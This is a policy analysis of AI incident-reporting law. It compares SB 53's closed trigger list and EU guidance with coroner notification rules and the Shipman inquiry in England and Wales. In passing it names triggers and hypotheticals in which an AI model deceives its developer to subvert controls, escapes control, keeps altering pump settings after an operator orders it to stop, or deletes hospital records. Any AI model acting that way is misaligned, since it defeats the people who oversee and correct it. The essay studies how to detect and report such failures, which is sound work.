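| Deception | Any deception of the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke it | Must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
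| Capability threshold | A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Removed |

The weights trigger changed most. The July version would have required a developer to report any theft of its model's weights, whether or not anyone had used them. The loss-of-control trigger changed less, because the July version already required some harm. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed a small firm's customer records but hurt nobody, the July version would have required a report. The enacted law requires one only if the episode also meets the deception trigger.

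The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower, although the July amendments had lowered its casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. The July version counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, so losses from a series of connected thefts could have added up to $1 billion. The September version counts only a single incident and no longer covers a model that merely assists a human's cyberattack.

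The September version requires every frontier developer to report, while the July version applied only to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. But the September version covers only frontier models, not all of a large developer's general-purpose models as the July version did.

The legislative record explains these changes only in general terms. In its second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include limiting some incident categories to "those that actually result in harm". At the hearing, Wiener said he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders and Governor Gavin Newsom's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, another co-sponsor, said they resulted from negotiations with both, according to the transcript in CalMatters'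 *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Neither the committee's analyses nor the transcript identifies who proposed the death-or-injury condition. The closest public requests are in the opponents' July letters. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers" and to "focus on actual risks and harms". They also argued that a developer could not feasibly report incidents in systems that other companies had built on its model and that it did not control. Chamber of Progress made a similar complaint about what a model "might enable". These letters fit the September changes well, but they do not prove that the opponents asked for the wording.

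The Chamber of Commerce coalition still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. In the passages of its September letter that the committee reproduced, the coalition no longer complained about vague triggers, and its main complaint about incident reporting was now that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days.

### The penalties behind the duty

Fair notice matters more as penalties rise. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident, with the amount depending on severity. The July version had a higher maximum but treated honest mistakes more gently:

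- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to correct a first violation without penalty;
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk, or an unknowing one with it;
- up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created such a risk, and $10 million for each later one.

The September amendments removed these tiers and the 30-day grace period. A company that honestly misread a trigger would have risked a fine of at most $100,000 under the July version. It now risks up to $1 million, though a court would presumably set a lower figure for an honest error. The law protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not missed reports. The Chamber of Commerce coalition therefore had some reason to object to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and to ask for at least 60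 days to correct violations. Even so, large frontier developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Doctors in England and Wales work under an open-ended list, but the regulations that require them to notify a coroner contain no penalty. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, can still act against a doctor whose fitness to practise is in doubt, and deliberately obstructing a coroner is a common-law offence. Neither sanction seems designed for a doctor who honestly misjudges whether a fall contributed to a death.

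A legislature can attach a criminal fine to an open-ended duty, although this comparison might suggest that serious penalties require a closed list. Northern Ireland makes it an offence not to notify the coroner, even though one of the triggers, "in such circumstances as may require investigation", is at least as vague as anything in SB 53. The example counts for less if prosecutors hardly ever use the offence.

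### Industry objections in Europe

Companies have made similar complaints about the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. In *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper reported "broad industry criticism" of undefined or vague terms, which confused companies trying to set up reporting systems. The European Commission tries to make several of these terms more precise in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

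The Act covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". The Commission proposes to ask whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the incident or malfunction. Indirect harm includes a patient's injury after a doctor relied on a faulty AI analysis of a scan, but not harm caused by users' unexpected errors.

The Act does not require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious, but the Commission would count only those that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". It reasons that without this filter, authorities could receive a flow of reports that require no action. This reasoning is close to the closed-list argument about small agencies.

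The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and brokers, objected in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) that the Commission had put no number on "large scale" and that some passages seemed to cover single incidents. One of the Commission's examples of indirect causation does involve a single person, whom a lender turns down because of a wrong credit score. AFME also found it confusing to combine indirect causes with "likely" ones without quantitative criteria. It wanted companies to report each incident only once, because financial firms already report under EU rules on data protection and digital resilience.

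AFME cited the Commission's treatment of property damage as an example of the objective criteria it wanted. The Commission would generally treat damage as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, but the damage must always exceed 5% of the purchase price. Under those two tests alone, the destruction of a €200 phone would qualify, but €9 million of damage to a €200 million factory would not. The Commission lists other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods, that might correct this result, but applying them requires the kind of judgement that the percentage was meant to reduce.

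### Clear wording and uncertain facts

A closed list tells a company which events count, but the company still has to work out whether one of them has happened. Suppose an AI agent at a water plant keeps changing pump settings after an operator tells it to stop, and a worker is injured. The developer may think it lost control of the model, or it may think its customer connected the stop button wrongly. If the list doesn't define "loss of control", careful lawyers could disagree about whether the incident must be reported, even after the engineers had agreed on what happened.

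The September amendments made some of these judgements harder. A security team can often establish that somebody copied a model's weights, but it may never learn whether the thieves or a later buyer used the model in a way that injured someone. Under the July version, a company could have applied the deception trigger by examining what the model did and whether it did so outside a test. Now someone must also decide whether the behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase at least as open to dispute as those the trade associations had criticised. The abandoned fifth trigger was probably the easiest to apply, because it depended on a threshold that the developer had set and tested itself.

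Supporters of the enacted list can fairly reply that a harm condition sometimes saves a company from making a difficult judgement, because if nobody is hurt, the company need not decide whether it lost control of its model. But the July version, which required injury or property damage, already offered most of that benefit.

The July list was also closed, and it would have given companies clearer notice of what to report about model weights and deception than the law that replaced it. The September changes are easier to defend as a way to reduce the number of reports than as a way to clarify the duty.

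### Filling gaps by amendment

Supporters of a closed list accept that it will miss some events, but argue that legislators can add them later. The registrar's list in England and Wales shows that this can work. Ministers and Parliament changed its rule about when a doctor had to have seen the patient, first during the pandemic and again afterwards, but they already knew that this rule was causing trouble.

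SB 53 gives some idea of how long a new AI law can take. Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025. He signed SB 53 that September, and developers' duty to report began in January 2026, about 15 months after the veto. A small amendment should be quicker than a new statute, but New York and Illinois copied California's four triggers, so three legislatures would have to act to close the same gap in all three states. The European Commission can revise guidance without new legislation, but its final guidance on Article 73 appears to be 16 months late.

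California has also given no one the specific task of keeping the incident list up to date. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its remit does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. In July 2025 the Chamber of Commerce coalition suggested that a legislative committee review the definition of a covered developer each year to keep it current. Legislators could have the incident list reviewed in the same way.

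A yearly review would still need evidence of what the list had missed, and a closed list does not require companies to supply it. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so they might reveal some cases. For others, such as a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone, legislators would have to rely on voluntary disclosures and the press.

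## The case for an open-ended list

A closed list covers only the failures its drafters have seen or can imagine, but AI systems also fail in ways that nobody has seen before. Legislators can amend the list to add such a failure only after somebody has told them about it. Supporters of an open-ended list think that, for a new technology, the law should require a report the first time an unfamiliar failure does serious harm, even if the list doesn't name it.

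The coroner lists show how closely drafters follow their own experience. The registrar's list of 1987 named abortion, anaesthetics and industrial poisoning. The doctor's list of 2019 names psychoactive substances, which according to the Ministry of Justice include the new drugs known as "legal highs". The 1987 list had no item for such drugs, but it did not need amending to cover deaths from them. A registrar who learned in 2010 that one of these drugs had killed somebody had to report the death because the list included unnatural deaths.

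People who draft AI lists have much less experience to draw on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus even on what an AI "incident" is. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used a public database of incidents to examine how AI systems came to cause harm. The most prominent cause was system errors or malfunctions, which the study describes as generally unexpected by developers, deployers and users.

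One of its examples is a computer program in Arkansas that calculated how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. Many lost hours although their health had not changed. The program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its results were wrong for more than 19% of recipients. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

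No legislature would have thought to list the mishandling of cerebral palsy. But a general duty to report serious harm might not have produced a report either, if the vendor believed its calculations were right. A duty to report harm that the vendor could not explain would have been more likely to produce one, because people were complaining about cuts that nothing in their health explained.

CSET also describes harm from systems that worked as intended. Starbucks used software to match staffing to expected customers, and its workers got shifts that changed at short notice and weekly hours that varied widely. A list of malfunctions would leave out such cases, however serious.

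American bank regulation provides a rough precedent. *AI Incident Collection* (Frase and Dixon, 2023) compares two reports that banks must file. The older one is due whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, and criminals learned to move money without triggering it. The later one covers suspicious activity, has room for free text, and uses categories that the Treasury updates as new trends appear. Frase and Dixon judged the later report messier and harder to analyse but much better at catching new kinds of crime, though they gave no figures. The comparison is also imperfect because AI developers, unlike money launderers, are not trying to evade a threshold. Still, banks today file both kinds of report, so the American government did not have to choose between a clear trigger and an open one.

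### Four ways to open a list

A legislature can open a list in at least four ways, and it can combine them:

- A residual clause adds cases of the same general kind as the listed ones. The duty holder decides whether a case qualifies when it happens.
- An unknown-cause clause adds cases that nobody can explain. The duty holder only has to decide whether it has an explanation.
- A list of examples illustrates a general test, and anything else that meets the test is reportable too.
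- A power to add items lets an agency or minister create new triggers by regulation, without a new statute.

The Ministry of Justice's guidance on one of the doctor's triggers, contact with a toxic substance, gives toxic solids, liquids and gases and radioactive material as examples, and makes clear that there are others. Courts often read general words in light of the specific ones beside them, so a company could argue that an event unlike any of the examples falls outside the test. A badly drafted residual clause has the same weakness. The doctor's list largely avoids it because "unnatural" has a meaning that does not depend on the nine named causes.

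Unlike the other three, a power to add items leaves the list closed at any given time. It helps the agency get reports of later occurrences of a new kind of event, but the agency has to learn of the first some other way.

Covid-19 shows how a power to add items and a residual clause can lead to different results for the same new event. The disease did not exist when the Ministry of Justice issued its first guidance in September 2019. By March 2022 the guidance for doctors stated that Covid-19 was notifiable under separate public health regulations, but that a death from it was not in itself a reason to notify the coroner. Those regulations date from 2010, so ministers must have added the disease later. The coroner list needed no new item because a new disease is still a natural one. An open-ended list therefore does not have to cover everything new, provided that its general test is based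 on something other than novelty.

### How the residual clause works for deaths

Under the ministry's definition, a death normally counts as unnatural unless natural disease alone explains it. Doctors know a great deal about how natural disease kills, so they can compare a strange death with what they know, even if they have never seen its cause before.

The ministry's example is somebody who dies of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after washing a partner's dusty overalls, however long ago. The trigger for occupational disease does not apply, because it covers only jobs that the dead person held, but the residual clause does. The clause may not be needed here, since asbestos might well count as a toxic substance, which is one of the nine named causes. But the doctor does not have to settle that before telling the coroner, because the death is reportable either way.

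Two low thresholds widen the doctor's duty to notify the coroner. Under the guidance, the doctor needs only "reasonable cause to suspect" a reportable cause, and that cause need only have made a more than trivial contribution to the death. Suppose a man with heart disease gets lost on a winter walk, and searchers find him dead the next morning. Cold does not fit comfortably into any of the nine causes. His doctor may believe that heart disease was the main cause and may be unsure whether the cold played any part. The doctor should still notify the coroner if there is reasonable cause to suspect that the cold made a more than trivial contribution.

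*The Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019* apply when the doctor "suspects" an unnatural death, so on a literal reading a careless doctor who suspected nothing would have no duty under the residual clause. The guidance uses a slightly different test, "reasonable cause to suspect", which is stricter because it depends on what the facts would suggest to a sensible doctor. A reporting rule for companies modelled on this system would do better to use the guidance's test.

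### Deaths that nobody can explain

Under the unknown-cause clause, a doctor who attended a patient and cannot determine why the patient died must notify the coroner, whatever the cause later turns out to be. Suppose a healthy woman of 40 dies in her sleep. Her general practitioner doesn't need to decide whether she died of an undiagnosed heart condition, a drug or a gas leak, or even whether her death was natural. The coroner can order a post-mortem examination to find out.

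Doctors cannot use the clause just to save themselves work. The Regulations require reasonable steps to find the cause, and the ministry expects "a conscientious appraisal of the known facts", including suitable consultation with colleagues or a medical examiner. But a doctor who thinks a death is clearly unnatural may notify the coroner without completing these enquiries. The enquiries also had to be short, because when the ministry issued its 2022 guidance, a death had to be registered within five days and registration needed a certificate.

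The certificate is also why few deaths fall outside the clause, since someone must record a cause for every death. A death normally needs no coroner if the attending doctor can honestly record a natural cause, but the coroner must be told if the doctor suspects an unnatural cause or doesn't know the cause.

For AI developers it often is, because none of the AI laws has an unknown-cause clause and no official requires a certificate stating what the system did and why.

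### What an AI version might look like

The wording below is an illustration based on the doctor's list, and its figures are arbitrary. A developer would have to notify a public agency if it had reasonable cause to suspect that one of its AI systems had contributed more than trivially to:

- (a) a death, a serious injury, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or damage to property of more than $1 million;
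- (b) any other harm as serious as those in (a).

It would also have to notify the agency of:

- (c) any event in which one of its systems was in use, and which caused harm of that seriousness or could readily have done so, if after reasonable steps the developer could not explain the system's part in the event, if any, within ten days of learning of it.

Like the European definition, item (a) lists harms without specifying how they come about. If an AI model's faulty calculations caused a bridge to collapse, the model's developer would have to report the collapse, although SB 53 would not require a report.

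Item (b) is the catch-all clause. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) gives the example of a fake image of an explosion at an American government building, which briefly pushed down the stock market. Suppose a similar image caused a longer fall and thousands of people sold their investments at a loss, but nobody was injured, no infrastructure failed and no property was damaged in the ordinary sense. If the company behind the image generator learned of its part, item (b) would require a report, provided the harm was serious enough.

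"Serious enough" is harder to apply than "unnatural". A company would have to decide how many people must lose their savings before the harm equals one serious injury. A doctor makes no such comparison, because every case is a death. AI also has no counterpart to natural disease, a familiar and well-understood cause of harm that can safely go unreported. A residual clause for AI therefore has to rely on the amount of harm, which makes it weaker than the coroners' clause it copies.

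Item (c) would cover the hospital whose computers failed during an operation, if the failure seriously harmed the patient or could easily have done so. The developer of the AI system running on those computers would have to report the event if, after ten days of honest effort, it still could not tell whether its system was involved.

Items (b) and (c) give companies less notice of what to report than a closed list would. A legislature could partly address this by fining companies only for missed reports under (a) and for deliberate concealment.

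### Unexplained but harmless behaviour

A more literal copy of the unknown-cause clause would require developers to report any behaviour they could not explain, which would be unworkable. A chatbot may answer an English question in Spanish, or give two different answers to the same question, and its developer often cannot trace the cause through billions of weights. A company with millions of users would file reports continuously, and nearly all of them would be worthless.

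The clause works for deaths because there is a limited number of them and every one is serious. Item (c) needs a severity filter to work as well, and the phrase "could readily have done so" is only a start. If engineers do not know why a system did something, they may not know how much worse the outcome could have been. A developer could conclude that an unexplained fault was minor because it caused no harm, when only luck had prevented harm.

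Dixon and Frase's definition of a near miss helps here. They count an event as a near miss if harm nearly occurred but chance prevented it or somebody intercepted it, as when a self-driving car runs a stop sign at an empty junction. Nobody needs to know why the car failed to stop in order to see that a pedestrian could have been crossing. The filter could follow the same logic and look at what the system was able to affect at the time. An unexplained act would count as potentially serious if two conditions held:

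- the system had the access or authority it needed to cause a harm in (a) or (b), for example because it could change drug doses, move money or switch off safety equipment;
- only luck or somebody's intervention prevented the harm.

Under this filter, a developer would not have to report a coding agent that inexplicably renamed files in an isolated test folder. If the same agent deleted a hospital's patient records, and an engineer happened to have copied them that morning, the developer would have ten days to explain the deletion or report it.

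A legislature could also set the filter by sector. Frase and Dixon suggested that all AI incidents involving law enforcement might be reportable regardless of severity, while a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs would not be. In a 2025 paper, Dixon and Frase list factors for assessing an incident's severity, including how many people were exposed, how long it lasted and whether the harm can be put right. They meant these as entries on a report form, but an agency could turn some of them into thresholds for mandatory reporting.

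The word "explain" needs a limit too. A doctor may certify a death as a heart attack without knowing why the artery blocked when it did. Likewise, a developer should not have to produce a complete theory of its model. It might be enough to reproduce the behaviour reliably, or to identify a change that stops it. Saying that the model "misread the instruction" would not be enough, because that only restates the failure. Even so, a company in a hurry could settle for the first plausible explanation, as a hurried doctor can on a death certificate.

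### Widening California's list

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned before SB 53, also addressed which events developers should have to report. It took no position on any particular bill, but called for criteria broad enough to cover unforeseen risks and tailored enough not to complicate risk assessment. It also argued that regulators can learn about new threats without listing every harm in advance if they define incidents by dangerous or damaging results, such as losses of life, property or money.

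Their practical advice was to start with "a tightly defined set of harms", because overly inclusive criteria in other fields had sometimes buried the useful reports. This is compatible with an open-ended list if the list defines harms narrowly but leaves their causes open. SB 53's catastrophe trigger is narrow about both, since it requires harm on an enormous scale and specifies what the model must have been doing.

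Bommasani and colleagues meant the narrow list as a starting point. They recommended that the agency in charge review reports frequently, look for unanticipated risks and consider whether to revise the criteria. They also suggested that policymakers consider giving agencies enough authority to widen the criteria themselves. Their precedent was California's data breach law, which the Legislature has amended several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats emerged. The law also supports the case for closed lists, because it shows that a legislature can keep a list up to date when it has the evidence.

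SB 53's opening findings praise the working group's principles, but the statute includes very few of these mechanisms. According to the text in AGORA, the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine who is subject to the law, not what counts as an incident.

The factors the department must weigh also concern which companies and models the law covers. They include how easily a company can tell, before training a model, whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. If the department found a new and dangerous kind of failure, it would have no duty to recommend adding it to the incident list. Even its recommendations on the other definitions have no effect until the Legislature acts.

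The Office of Emergency Services cannot add triggers either. It can make regulations on incident reporting only to designate equivalent federal rules. Those rules may be stricter than California's, so in theory a federal standard with a wider list could qualify. But each developer chooses whether to use that standard, and few would accept a wider duty unless federal law already bound them to it.

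The office's annual summary will not show legislators the failures that the list leaves out, because it covers only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The Attorney General will publish a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports, which might mention other dangers in anonymised form. Legislators would be more likely to find the missing failures there, but only if employees are willing to come forward.

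### Voluntary reports beside a mandatory list

CSET researchers have proposed dealing with unforeseen incidents partly outside the mandatory list. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommended three channels. Companies would have to report "covered incidents", companies and individuals could voluntarily report others, and members of the public could report harm they had experienced or seen. Dixon and Frase left the definition of covered incidents to later work, which would base it on type of harm, scale and kind of organisation so that the duty would be proportionate. They expected the voluntary and public channels to pick up incidents outside the mandatory scope, including new ones that emerge only once people use a system.

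A voluntary channel needs no exact definition and carries no risk of a fine for misreading one. Dixon and Frase thought offering such a channel might also reduce resistance to mandatory reporting. Bommasani and colleagues likewise favoured mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary reports from users.

But reporting of the least familiar failures would then depend on the least reliable channel. In their review of American healthcare, Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting alone can produce few reports and miss incidents, and they suggested that organisations had little incentive to report without an obligation. A developer whose model has just done something alarming and inexplicable has, if anything, more reason than a hospital to keep quiet. Users and journalists have no such motive, but they see only what happens in public and can seldom tell what went wrong inside the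 system.

Their 2025 paper moves some of these cases into the mandatory part. It would require reports of near misses as well as incidents, because near misses can give early warning of new risks and reveal what prevented the harm. Reporting would normally remain voluntary for hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. For example, an unpatched weakness in a model would be a hazard, and an attack exploiting it that an engineer stopped just in time would be a near miss.

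The paper's definition of an incident covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, whether the AI system caused it directly or indirectly. "Communities" can be read broadly, and the definition does not require the harm to be serious. If mandatory reporting applied this definition literally, it would cover much more than the illustrative clause above and would have an even greater need for a severity filter.

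California already has a small voluntary reporting channel alongside its mandatory one. The statute encourages developers to report on smaller models and lets members of the public report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may review what they send but does not have to. However, both routes are for "critical safety incidents" as the statute defines them, so they allow more people to report, and about more models, without adding to the four kinds of event on the list.

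## The case for independent review of every case

With both open-ended and closed lists, someone close to the event first decides whether to report it, such as the doctor who treated the patient or the company that built the model. Supporters of a third approach think no wording can make up for this, because a person who both applies the list and supplies the facts can describe the event so that nothing on the list applies. They want someone independent to look at every case, whether or not anyone has reported it. In England and Wales, the argument gained most of its force from the crimes of Harold Shipman, a general practitioner in Hyde, near Manchester.

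### Harold Shipman's certificates

A jury convicted Shipman in January 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry that followed, found in its First Report (2002) that he had killed at least 215 over 24 years. The Health Foundation, a charity, gives the inquiry's final total as about 250. The inquiry's Third Report, *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners* (Smith, 2003), examined why the official checks on causes of death had not stopped him.

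Many of the patients died suddenly, in circumstances where Smith thought no honest doctor could have claimed to know the cause. Those deaths should have been reported to the coroner, but Shipman certified them himself, usually with a plausible natural cause. He was the attending doctor and generally completed the form with care, so nothing on the registrar's list applied unless a relative raised a doubt. To prevent that, he told relatives who remarked on how sudden a death was that it might have been unexpected to them but not to him. He also warned families that a report to the coroner would mean a post-mortem examination and probably a delayed funeral.

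Doctors had no statutory duty to notify the coroner at that time. Today's list would have made Shipman's failure to notify unlawful, but that would hardly have deterred him, because he was already concealing murders.

Two deaths in 1996 show how little a registrar's query could achieve. Shipman had killed both patients and certified their deaths as due to "natural causes", which does not identify what a person died of. The registrars were unsure whether to accept this and asked the General Register Office, which wrongly advised them they could. Smith doubted that the right advice would have changed much, because Shipman would have supplied a more specific disease and the registrar would have recorded it.

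The coroner investigated only two of the killings and wrongly attributed both to natural causes. One of the two victims, Renate Overton, had lived for 14 months in a persistent vegetative state after Shipman gave her an overdose of diamorphine or morphine. In a few other cases, Shipman probably discussed the death informally with the coroner's staff, who let him certify it. They accepted "old age" as Kathleen Grundy's cause of death without speaking to her daughter.

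Smith did not blame the registrars, who had little information beyond the certificate. Four of them worked at the local office, each with her own register, so none saw all the deaths that Shipman certified. Smith criticised the coroner's office for making decisions too informally and taking doctors at their word, but these failings made no difference to most of the killings, because the coroner was never told of those deaths. She thought the most serious fault was the system's dependence on the integrity and judgement of a single doctor. That dependence also meant that a doctor could make an honest mistake, or be pressed by families or colleagues not to involve the coroner.

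### A second doctor who asked nobody else

England and Wales already had a form of independent review, but only for cremations. A second doctor had to confirm the cause of death, and a third, the crematorium's medical referee, had to check the forms. Of Shipman's 215 victims, 172 went through these procedures, a total calculated from figures in *Death Certification and Investigation in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Hodder, McAuley and colleagues, 2003), a government review known as the Luce review after its chair, Tom Luce.

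The doctor who signed the first cremation form usually chose the second doctor. Shipman would visit a colleague's surgery and give a full and persuasive account of the patient's illness. The colleague examined the body, often briefly, but did not see the medical records. The form asked whether the second doctor had questioned a relative, a nurse or anyone else who knew about the death. Some crematoria required at least one yes, but the one Shipman's colleagues dealt with did not. In the vast majority of cases, they asked nobody but Shipman.

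The medical referees added little. One of them, Betty Hinchliffe, authorised the cremation of 176 of Shipman's patients, 107 of whom he had killed. Smith found that her checks were essentially clerical, as were those of many referees elsewhere.

Smith thought that requiring the second doctor to question a relative or carer would have deterred Shipman and would probably have led to his detection at some stage. She was less hopeful about stricter referees, because Shipman might have learned to complete the forms in a way that raised no questions. An independent reviewer therefore also needs a source of facts that the doctor does not control.

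### Two plans for reform

Smith's team first tried to keep a list. The team's discussion paper proposed letting a single doctor certify an "expected" death that fell outside a longer list of reportable circumstances. The team abandoned the plan, partly because it could not find a simple definition of an expected death. Most doctors used the term for any death they felt able to certify. The list also became long and complex, and Smith doubted that anyone who consulted it only occasionally would know it well enough to make sound decisions.

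Smith recommended instead that every death go to a new national Coroner Service, with no fixed categories for deciding which ones needed detailed investigation. One form would record the circumstances of the death and another the medical history. A trained investigator would compare both with what a relative or carer said, then either certify the death or pass it to a medically qualified coroner. The service could add any new kind of danger to the investigators' instructions, which she thought far easier than telling every doctor about it.

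An investigator could still miss a case if two people, such as a doctor and the nurse in charge of a care home, had agreed on a false story. Smith therefore wanted the service to pick some certified deaths at random for fuller investigation. She also wanted it to be able to examine all the deaths that one doctor had certified, which coroners could not do unless somebody reported each death. Her plan would still have required professionals to report any evidence of crime, malpractice or neglect that they came across in connection with a death.

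The Luce review also proposed radical change, but it kept the category of reportable deaths and relied on doctors to recognise them. Under its plan, a second doctor would review the cause of death and the first doctor's decision not to involve the coroner. If either doctor thought the death was reportable, it would go to the coroner. For deaths outside hospital, the second doctor would come from an approved panel and be trained in which deaths to report.

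Smith thought this too close to the cremation system. The first doctor would choose the second from the panel, and the second would not have to contact the family, who would only be told they could get in touch. She was also certain that Shipman, whom many considered the best doctor in Hyde, would have been on the panel.

### Medical examiners since September 2024

Governments took two decades to put independent review of every death into law. The House of Commons Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Reform of the Coroners System and Death Certification* (2006) criticised "continued inaction" after the two reports and warned that a lack of money threatened the improvements proposed in a draft Bill. Parliament legislated for medical examiners in 2009. The health service began to introduce them in 2019, though it had no legal duty to use them. By August 2024 they were reviewing almost all deaths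 in acute hospital trusts and a growing share of deaths elsewhere, according to the government's *An overview of the death certification reforms* (2024).

The compulsory system falls between the two plans. Like the Luce review's plan, it relies on a second doctor, the examiner, who must not have cared for the patient and who reviews deaths for some sessions each week, separately from clinical work. But the examiner has better access to the facts than the old cremation doctors had. The certifying doctor must make the patient's records available, and the examiner has a legal right to see them and must review all that seem relevant, as the Royal College of Pathologists' *Death certification reforms* (2024) explains.

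The doctor's list has survived, but somebody other than the treating doctor now checks whether it applies.

The registrar now receives the certificate from the medical examiner instead of the certifying doctor. A death cannot be registered until the examiner or the coroner has confirmed the cause, and the family's five days to register it start only then. A slow review can delay a funeral, but it does not make the family miss the deadline. Crematorium referees no longer check the cause of death and cannot ask for a post-mortem examination, so for most deaths the medical examiner is now the only independent check.

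An examiner would have had a better chance of catching Shipman than the cremation system did. But a general practitioner writes many of the records that an examiner reads, so much would have depended on the family. Smith wanted somebody to question a relative or carer about every death, because many of the victims' families did not realise that what they knew was a cause for concern. An examiner only has to take reasonable steps to discuss the cause of death with a relative, and a shocked or trusting family may say little.

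Smith had two other reasons for preferring investigators to a second doctor. Doctors' time was scarce and expensive, and doctors in a rural area were likely to know one another. The 2024 system accepts the first problem and tries to manage the second by requiring hospital trusts to respect the examiners' independence.

Some evidence suggests that the review changes what death certificates contain. The Office for National Statistics' *Death Certification Reform* (2012), an early case study, found that the share of deaths attributed mainly to respiratory disease fell by 7% after medical examiners reviewed them. The certificates also generally mentioned more conditions. This suggests that examiners improve the statistics, but gives little idea of how often they would uncover a crime or serious negligence, which are much rarer than poorly worded certificates.

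The reforms have also created new ways for cases to be delayed. A coroner may decide that a death needs no investigation while the doctors still feel unable to certify it, so the case goes back and forth. The Chief Coroner calls this "ping pong" and warns that long disagreements do not help bereaved families. The suggested solution is for the coroner to open an investigation on the ground that the cause is unknown, so the unknown-cause clause settles disputes as well as starting referrals.

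Another problem arises when a coroner orders a post-mortem examination before deciding whether to investigate, and then decides not to. The pathologist's report goes back to the doctors, who may disagree with it, and the family may have to discuss the findings a second time. The Chief Coroner advises coroners to avoid this by opening an investigation first.

### Independent checks on AI developers

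An AI developer can have as much control over the facts as a certifying doctor has. Suppose a patient dies after an AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. The developer's engineers study the logs and conclude that a nurse entered the patient's weight wrongly and that the system did not contribute to the death. Given that conclusion, even the illustrative open-ended clause would not require a report. Its unknown-cause item would not require one either, because the developer has an explanation. The engineers may be right, but the hospital may be unable to read the developer's logs, and no official would compare them with what the nurse remembers.

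None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union gives anyone the job of reviewing every serious case, as medical examiners do with deaths. Like the coroner in Shipman's day, California's Office of Emergency Services depends on someone telling it about a case.

Illinois comes closest, because SB 315 will require independent safety audits from 2028. These audits examine a company, whereas a medical examiner looks at an individual death. An audit could still uncover missed reports if the auditor were free to choose cases from the company's incident records. If the auditor only confirmed that the company had a reporting procedure and had completed its forms, the audit would probably miss unreported incidents, just as the referees' check at Shipman's local crematorium missed his murders.

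California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary scheme in which the state would approve private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to assess developers' safety measures. Under the bill as introduced, developers that passed the assessment would have some protection against lawsuits over harm their models caused. The Legislature did not pass the bill that year. A company with something to hide is unlikely to join a voluntary scheme. If developers could also choose their own verifier, the scheme would share a weakness Smith saw in the Luce plan.

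In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach behind California's SB 53. The law lets frontier companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. But Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

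That verification can fail as it did in the cremation system, where Shipman's colleagues relied on his own account of the deaths. A verifier who reads only what the company has written could be misled in the same way. To check the company's account, the verifier would need logs that its staff cannot alter, or accounts from the deployers and users who saw what happened.

Independent reviewers may also be hard to find. Smith doubted that a second doctor could be independent where the medical community was small, and the group of people who have worked closely with frontier models is also small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which develop such models. Another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not evidence of bias, but an audit system would have to draw its staff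 from the same small group. Smith proposed using trained investigators from outside the profession, with ready access to expert advice. Reviewers of AI incidents could work similarly, since comparing a developer's account with a hospital's does not always require a machine-learning engineer.

### Deaths can be counted

Critics of independent review for AI object that there are too many interactions to review. England and Wales had about 533,000 deaths in 2001, according to the Luce review, whereas AI models handle billions of interactions, and reviewers could read only a tiny fraction of them. A death is also easy to recognize and has to be registered, while nothing comparable marks an AI response as harmful.

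Reading a random sample of interactions would not solve this, because serious failures are rare. Suppose one interaction in ten million goes badly wrong. Reviewers who read 100,000 interactions would have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and they would need to read about 30 million to have a 95% chance. Software could do most of the reading, but somebody would then have to check what it missed.

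Reviewers could instead start from anomalies a developer has already logged, such as customer complaints, alerts from monitoring software and actions that a safeguard blocked. A law could require independent review of every logged case in which somebody died or was seriously injured, and of a random sample of the rest.

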